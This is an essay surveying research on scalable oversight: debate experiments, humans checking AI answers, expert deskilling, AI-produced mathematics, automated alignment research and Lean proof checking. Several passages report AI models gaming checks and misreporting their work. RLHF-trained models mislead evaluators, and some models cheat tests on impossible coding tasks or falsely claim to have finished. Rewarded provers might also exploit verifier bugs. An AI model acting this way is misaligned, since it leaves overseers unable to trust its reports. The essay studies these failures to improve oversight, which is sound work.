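The best-known form of help is debate, in which two AI models or two people argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can follow the exchange without knowing the subject.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from the student debating team. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read, and debaters could show them short verified quotations. The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the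 time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

Some judges were much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, although picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates such differences.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used newer models and picked the most persuasive of several drafts of each argument (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help.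 In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did.

In both experiments, the judge knew less only because the researchers withheld a story. Someone without medical training can't catch up with a doctor by reading a few quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included subjects such as mathematics and science, and used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

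A recent experiment with people also found a modest benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant left it at about 50%. However, the debate group started below 50%, so even random answers the second time would have raised its score. Comparing the final scores is fairer, and they differ by nine points. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of that gap.

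| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with one adviser | Judges' accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | 49% | 58% |

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy, but discussion among the judges did not. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people and gave more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate.

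People's prior beliefs also affect how much a debate helps them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate worked better than consultancy for assessing claims about COVID-19, but that it most helped people with mainstream beliefs, who presumably needed it least.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this rate to represent a worst case, in which people have trained a model by rewarding answers that merely sound true. But the models people use are right much more often, so a judge who always agreed with them would score well above 50%.

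Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. With a consultant who is right half of the time, the judge's accuracy is (0.9 + 0.4)/2, or 65%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

The judge would have scored 90% by agreeing every time, so help that beats the first figure may still be worse than no checking at all.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They also tested "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The AI judges found the model about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which may be worthwhile for an overseer whose main job is to catch mistakes.

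### People checking a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made this harder comparison with people. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they sent the model no messages. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

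In the group's own first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had got three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. Participants scored 55% before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, both below the model's 75%.

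Participants usually missed the model's mistakes, even though their accuracy over all four questions was 71%. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly. They must therefore have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. If overruling a wrong answer counts as a hit, their balanced accuracy was about 0.60.

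Even some of those 72 successes owed little to the overseer. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This kind of cross-examination takes no legal or medical training, but it would not work on a model that is consistently wrong. Reading both arguments seemed to help people when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants' scores on numeracy and logic tests predicted their accuracy weakly or not at all.

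The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields, for $17.50 a question. For each one, they guessed an answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

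The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly worse. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, beating all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the model's answer helps poor researchers and hinders good ones. Ten people are too few to establish that, but an organisation that finds an unusually good researcher might try withholding the model's answer until they have finished.

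### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

On average, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, includes some of their explanations. One participant had found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer and concluded that the AI must be right. Another hadn't fully understood the legal question and went with the AI because it was usually correct.

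Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. But some increase in confidence would be reasonable even without bias. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer and finds no contradiction should end up about 83% sure:

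(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 0.83.

When overseers who don't know the subject spend 20 minutes checking a wrong answer, they will usually trust it more afterward, because their research misses most errors. Bias probably made this worse, since one participant described checking whether the research matched the AI's answer.

AI monitors of physics traces did a little better when they gave a verdict before seeing the trusted answer. The freelancers also recorded a guess before seeing GPT-4's answer, but this didn't prevent the bias, presumably because most of them knew too little to make a useful guess. Committing to a view in advance should help more when the overseer knows enough to form one. Recchia and colleagues note that the bias may not carry over to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to check.

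Hiding the answer may not be enough, because an overseer can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator judging whether a model is truthful when it claims to be aligned with human values. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so capable at other tasks.

### When a model trains on the overseer's approval

Developers have long trained models on human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, though nobody had intended to make it deceptive. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions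 about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

An overseer may catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes after training even if the overseer's ability hasn't changed. For example, an overseer might notice arithmetic slips but never check citations. Training the model on that overseer's approval discourages arithmetic slips but not false citations, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones the overseer misses. A catch rate measured before training may therefore be too high for the trained model.

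Later work, often using AI judges, has examined whether debate provides better training feedback. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, models trained to debate before a weaker AI judge became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from four oversight games, in which every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. These studies don't show whether a specialist, or someone with an hour instead of ten minutes, would have resisted the persuasive answers of 2024.

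### Doubting a score without changing one's own

In Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026), twelve people with teaching experience checked an AI that scored educational videos. They first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

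The teachers disagreed with 44% of the scores that contained planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Larger errors were easier to notice. The teachers caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The teachers seldom acted on their judgements of the AI's scores. They changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. However, a teacher who rejects a wrong AI score should usually keep their own, so the 21% figure partly reflects good judgement. The 17% figure is more worrying, because the teachers' original scores were often wrong and they mostly kept them even when the AI's score was correct.

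Noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills, and acting depends partly on what the overseer is allowed to do. The teachers could disagree with the AI or revise their own scores, but they couldn't send the AI's score back for review. Dong and colleagues suggest that such disagreement should prompt someone to look again.

The experiment didn't test knowledge of the subject, because the researchers excluded planted errors that a person could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. But one error that the researchers hadn't planted did require such knowledge. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in prophase I, although it happens earlier, in interphase. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 teachers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

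### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

If people and AI make different mistakes, combining their judgments could work better than having one check all of the other's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of people recruited online was correct for 80.6%.

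On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the people scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%. Letting the people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving the people some of the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but seeing the AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence led people to rely on it too much. As people became more practised, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate.

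This arrangement misses errors the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody checked the other 125, more than half, because the AI was confident about those sentences. A model that reaches a right answer through a familiar shortcut may be just as confident, and then an overseer who sees only the doubtful cases would never read its reasoning.

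People may still have something to contribute when the AI knows more facts. In a blog post and the discussion below it, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, even if they express those values badly. One reader objected that people are inconsistent, and that if an AI could predict a human committee's decision, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The reply was that someone would still have to check the prediction. Human values also help determine which reasons are illegitimate for a model to use. For example, whether it may use a patient's sex in a diagnosis depends partly on what doctors and patients are willing to accept.

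### The missing comparison between experts and novices

None of these experiments shows how much an overseer's expertise matters, and no 2026 study seems to have tested this directly by giving experts and novices the same model's answers with the same help. Carro and colleagues varied judges' prior beliefs, but all the judges were non-experts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched scientists question a system about their own papers, but included no non-experts for comparison.

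The closest evidence comes from the freelancers, who reported whether they had experience in medicine, law or invented languages. None of these made a significant difference to the probability they assigned to the right answers. But the analysis looked for an effect across all 48 questions together, so questions about surgery and Lojban would have diluted any advantage a lawyer had on contract law. The result is therefore weak evidence that expertise doesn't help.

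A better test would give doctors and lawyers the same set of medical and legal answers to check. Each group would be experts on one half and novices on the other, which would help separate knowledge of a subject from general carefulness. Some of the correct answers would need to be supported by bad arguments, and the overseers would have to say what was wrong with each argument. Otherwise, a doctor who simply recognised the right diagnosis would get full marks without checking the reasoning.

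## Fields with few experts, poorly tested experts or none

Testing doctors and lawyers on each other's questions would require doctors who can reliably tell good medical reasoning from bad. An organisation that needs overseers can't always find such people. A field may have too few experts for the amount of work, or its experts may be out of practice. Some people have the title and years of experience but have never learned whether their judgements were right, and some questions have no experts yet.

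### More proofs than people to read them

Mathematics has experts who are excellent at judging proofs, but AI can now produce proofs much faster than they can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which it values very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

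OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Confirming a sign error takes little expertise, but the checker has to read the line that contains it. Someone who read only one of the two papers that used the construction might have found nothing wrong with it.

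The release also includes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof relies on two other new results from the release, which no one had confirmed when they wrote. A referee could find every step in the paper sound and still not know whether its conclusion is true.

Three withdrawals out of 722 would be a very good record if there were no other serious mistakes. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 other mathematics papers, all posted before August 2026. About 6% had a central claim that needed reworking, and another 30% had a smaller error that was simple to repair. But that search was meant to find mistakes, whereas the three withdrawals reflect only what came to light within a day.

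*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a deliberate search for more mistakes in OpenAI's papers. A checking program run on eleven of them found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions survived revision. Mistakes therefore seem common in these papers but seldom fatal. Eleven is a small sample, though, and Liu's own group built the program.

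Even the right expert may be unable to give a useful reading. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it as unintelligible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Understanding those ideas would take them far longer than checking the proofs.

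Readers of these papers can judge whether an argument is valid, but they have almost no way to learn how the model found it. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these summaries "reasoning traces", a label that Leech and colleagues reject.

### Rationing the reviewers

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has begun to ration its reviewers' time. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but STOC now lists 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, instead of eight.

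STOC now limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the work. Most unusually, each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. The author is the first person who can oversee what the AI wrote, so the video gives reviewers some evidence of whether anyone has done so.

Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves expert time, but it will sometimes penalise a sound proof because its author explains it badly. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask why a lemma is true,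 whereas the judges in Collins's imitation games chose the questions. A short live interview would be a harder test, but it would take up the time that the rules are meant to save.

The committee calls the rules an experiment. Authors will learn its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the talks help identify bad papers.

### Specialists out of practice

Even a field with enough experts can gradually lose them if AI does the work that maintains their skills. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth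 that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the study did not compare these doctors with similar doctors who had never used the AI. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors also found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than before they had it. A loss of skill could explain both the drop and this lower rate, but so could tiredness or a change in the patients.

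If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. People who expect a machine to flag things may search less carefully, but they might recover within days of losing it, whereas lost skill would take longer to regain. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove the AI for several months and see how quickly detection recovered. The difference matters to an organisation that relies on people as a backup for an automatic monitor, because a reminder might restore attention but not lost skill.

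Beginners may have more to lose from using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The quiz came straight after the lesson, so it can't show whether the difference would have lasted.

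Surgery is an older example of trainees losing their part in the work. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how trainees take part in conventional operations because the senior surgeon needs their help. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything alone, so many trainees mostly watched. The few who became good at robotic surgery had often practised outside the official programme.

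A profession could take years to notice this problem. Suppose careers last 30 years, members are spread evenly across them, and recruitment stops today. After ten years, a third of the members will have left, but the rest will all have at least ten years' experience, and average experience will have risen from 15 years to 20. A test of current members might therefore find them more skilled than before. Few professions will stop recruiting entirely, but one whose recruits learn little could produce similarly reassuring results for a while if employers test only their senior staff.

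### Experience without feedback

Some specialists practise constantly and still don't improve. James Shanteau tried to explain why in *Competence in Experts* (1992). Earlier studies had found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers performed badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared in both groups. Shanteau argued that the difference was largely due to the tasks. The table lists some of the task features he identified.

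| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Similar cases recur | Each case is unusual |
| They learn how their judgements turned out | They seldom find out |
| They can break the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |

Checking the algebra in a reasoning trace mostly belongs in the left-hand column. Judging whether a model has a hidden aim belongs in the right-hand column, because the judgment is about behaviour, the developer keeps replacing the system, and the overseer may never learn the truth. The list is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, regular cues and prompt feedback, but it doesn't show how much each feature matters.

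Philip Tetlock measured how well experts forecast in an unfavourable field. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than about other subjects. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

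These experts did eventually learn what had happened, but many explained their mistakes away by saying that they had almost been right or that the event was still coming. Feedback is of little use to someone who can interpret any outcome as a success. Similarly, an overseer who has approved a flawed trace can easily dismiss the flaw as harmless if the answer was right.

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In a 1965 experiment, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five possible answers. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, but their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The extra information had given them more material for a convincing story.

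Agreement can increase in the same way. Suppose three overseers each judge 70% of traces correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will be unanimous on about 37% of traces and right about 93% of those. Now suppose they train together, learn the same bad habits and end up giving identical verdicts. They will be unanimous every time but still right only 70% of the time. A manager who used agreement to measure quality would see unanimity rise from 37% to 100% and might conclude that the training had improved the overseers' judgment.

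Tetlock later found a partial remedy. He helped run forecasting tournaments in which volunteers gave exact probabilities for events with clear deadlines, so they couldn't easily reinterpret a miss. The best forecasters were much more accurate than most, and largely kept their lead from year to year. An organisation could similarly ask overseers to record the probability that each trace is sound, but it could score them only on traces whose faults somebody already knows.

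### Research at the edge of knowledge

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. According to Liu, the proof came as computer-checkable code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. At one line per second for eight hours a day, the code would take about 590 days to read, so no referee can judge such a proof by reading it.

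A lack of experts hardly matters for checking whether a formal proof is correct, because a program can check each line and a proof that passes can't rest on an invalid step. Mathematicians still have to find out which ideas made the proof work, and nobody was an expert on those ideas when it appeared, but they can study them knowing that the theorem is true. A lack of experts is a much bigger problem where no program can do the checking.

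### The fuzzy-task argument

One such field is AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A leading proposal is to give more and more of this research to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that these agents could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

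The argument starts from the premise that the research must estimate the probability that the next model is not "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. To be useful, the estimate must be well calibrated. If researchers give each of a hundred models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 of them should be safe.

Producing that estimate involves fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed check for success and on which competent judges may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. On others, people's judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment depends on several of these, including measurement. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests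 of honesty, and decide how much they can conclude from the results.

Another is combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, so the odds that it isn't are 4 to 1. Each paper reports a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds become

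4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce these results as often as a safe one. The odds are then only

4 / (0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 40 to 1.

The chance of scheming is about 1 in 41 instead of 1 in 4,097. The agents could never raise the odds against scheming above 40 to 1 by writing more papers based on the same theory. All ten papers could be free of mistakes, so someone who refereed each one carefully would still miss the problem.

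People also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research done by AI agents to be harder to notice. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training data and weights may all make the same mistake, and they can produce more research than people have time to review. Eventually their arguments might use concepts that people can't follow.

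Researchers in other sciences can recover from bad judgement because they can try again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little damage. In alignment, researchers might discover that an estimate was too optimistic only after a dangerous model was in use. The agents would therefore have to get their fuzzy tasks right the first time, and they can't reliably learn to do that from human approval.

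### Why smaller parts don't settle it

Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones. Suppose the evidence includes an experiment on a small model that researchers deliberately trained to scheme. Competent people can settle whether the code ran as intended and whether the statistics are right. But an overseer must also decide how relevant the experiment is to a much larger model that nobody trained to scheme.

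The overseer can divide that question again. Someone can look up how the two models' sizes and training differ, but then has to judge whether the differences matter. However finely the overseer divides the problem, some part will probably require judging how far a result carries over to a situation nobody has observed. The overseer also has to combine the answers, and the example of the ten papers shows how badly that can go even if every answer is right.

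Bowkis and colleagues say splitting still helps as long as people can judge the parts better than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in alignment. They also suggest that agents could design a few highly informative experiments to replace a large body of papers, which would give reviewers less to read and fewer hidden connections to work out.

The argument shows how the plan could fail but doesn't establish how likely that is. Nobody has measured how often alignment research done by AI contains errors that experienced reviewers miss, or compared it with human research of the same kind. Evidence from current models is suggestive but incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. Those failures were easy to count because the developers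 knew that the tasks were impossible, but alignment research seldom has such a clear standard. The field is also young, and much of what good researchers know about which results to trust is probably unwritten, so agents may not learn it from papers.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Optimists reply that an overseer can judge research without being able to do it, because judging work is often easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this case in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. People can tell a good phone from a bad one without being able to build either, and academics can review papers that would have taken them much longer to write.

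In mathematics, a counterexample can be much easier to check than to find. A reader has to examine only one object, whereas finding it may have meant searching through countless others. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. The Jacobian counterexample was extremely quick to verify, although mathematicians had failed to find it for decades. Some of the 78 are harder to check because they need long proofs of their own.

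Most of the other results are general proofs, which take longer to read. In First Proof's third round, AI wrote the proofs cheaply, but grading them took 30 specialists two days. Grading presumably took less ingenuity than inventing the proofs would have, but it used far more scarce expert time than generating them with AI did. An overseer with many proofs to read before a deadline will care more about the time than the ingenuity.

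Judging also includes two different jobs, confirming errors that have been pointed out and finding those that haven't. Liu argues that confirming is easier, citing evidence that language models that fail to locate a mistake can often correct it once they know where it is. A draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, had passed twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models before Liu's program found an error in it. Once the authors were shown the error, they could judge it and consider the suggested fixes. To approve the draft, they would have needed to know that it contained no such error, which the twelve clean reports had not established.

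The reply is weakest for the overall estimate of safety. Suppose a political adviser says there is a 70% chance of an election this year. A listener can check the adviser's dates, but has to make a forecast to decide whether 70% is too high. Similarly, an overseer told that a model is 99% likely to be safe can verify many of the facts behind that number without being able to produce it. To judge whether the number is right, the overseer has to weigh the same evidence. A debate between AI systems might reveal evidence the overseer had missed, but it wouldn't show how much that evidence should count.

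Bowkis and colleagues propose testing some of this with fuzzy tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly. Researchers could then see which kinds of help bring the non-experts closest to the experts. This would resemble the sandwiching experiments, but the tasks would involve combining judgements instead of answering questions with known answers. It could show that a method works for people who know less than an existing expert, but researchers would still have to guess whether it works beyond the best experts.

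### Learning from a stronger player

Machines already play board games better than any person, and experts can sometimes learn from them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people didn't already have.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions. They also compared patterns from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept the concepts that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero.

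Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, having learned from examples without any explanation in words.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from easier positions or practice. The researchers also discarded concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The study counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. That standard is sensible in chess, where AlphaZero's moves win games, but it measures how well the grandmasters learned to agree with the program.

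Go shows why agreement with a stronger player isn't always enough. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, from 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than people. The program's attack revealed that KataGo could fail to detect that an opponent was surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the attack and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. Experts had little reason to suspect such a basic weakness after years of excellent results, but a person could exploit it once a machine had exposed it.

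Both studies suggest that people can gain expertise about a system stronger than they are, if someone finds a good way to teach it. But games of Go and chess have clear results, so a grandmaster who learned a bad idea from AlphaZero would soon start losing with it. A reviewer who learned a bad way of judging alignment research from an AI agent might get no warning, and would probably agree with the agent more often than before.

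## Substitutes for a missing expert: formal proof, AI graders and independent reuse

An organisation without the right expert needs another way to catch a bad argument. In mathematics, the strictest way is to have a program check every step of a proof.

### What Lean checks

The most popular of these programs is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the problem Lean addresses, which is that no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. Someone first rewrites the theorem and its proof as code. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results.

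People can use Lean to verify an argument they don't fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze still had some doubts about one of his proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and needed to make only minor corrections.

But the kernel checks only the statement in the code, which may not be what people meant. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4, which is wrong. Lean treats 12 and 24 as whole numbers unless the code specifies otherwise, and it rounds down when it divides whole numbers. Both 12/24 and 1/4 then equal 0, so Lean would accept a proof that they are equal, and every step of that proof would be sound. A reader needs to know how Lean divides, as well as what a fraction is, to object.

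*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof can reduce the human's job to checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem. That would save a lot of reading. The Ramanujan Challenge, a 2026 competition to prove formulas for constants such as π, received 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person verifying a formal proof has to inspect only the problem statement, the definitions and the axioms.

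The axioms matter because a proof can assume what it should establish. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an unfinished proof compile. A simple script can find both. The experts judged the code correct in none of the submissions that used them, compared with 58% of the other submissions that used Lean. Checking the theorem's statement takes more knowledge. The experts examined four Lean solutions to one of the competition's open conjectures. One was a complete proof, one proved only part of the result, and two had not formalised the theorem's statement at all.

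The kernel itself occasionally has bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Running a second, independently written checker helps, but Lean's release notes describe another bug for which a bogus proof passed both. Such proofs are unlikely to arise by accident, but a model rewarded for getting proofs past Lean might learn to look for bugs. The overseer would then need an expert in proof software more than one in number theory.

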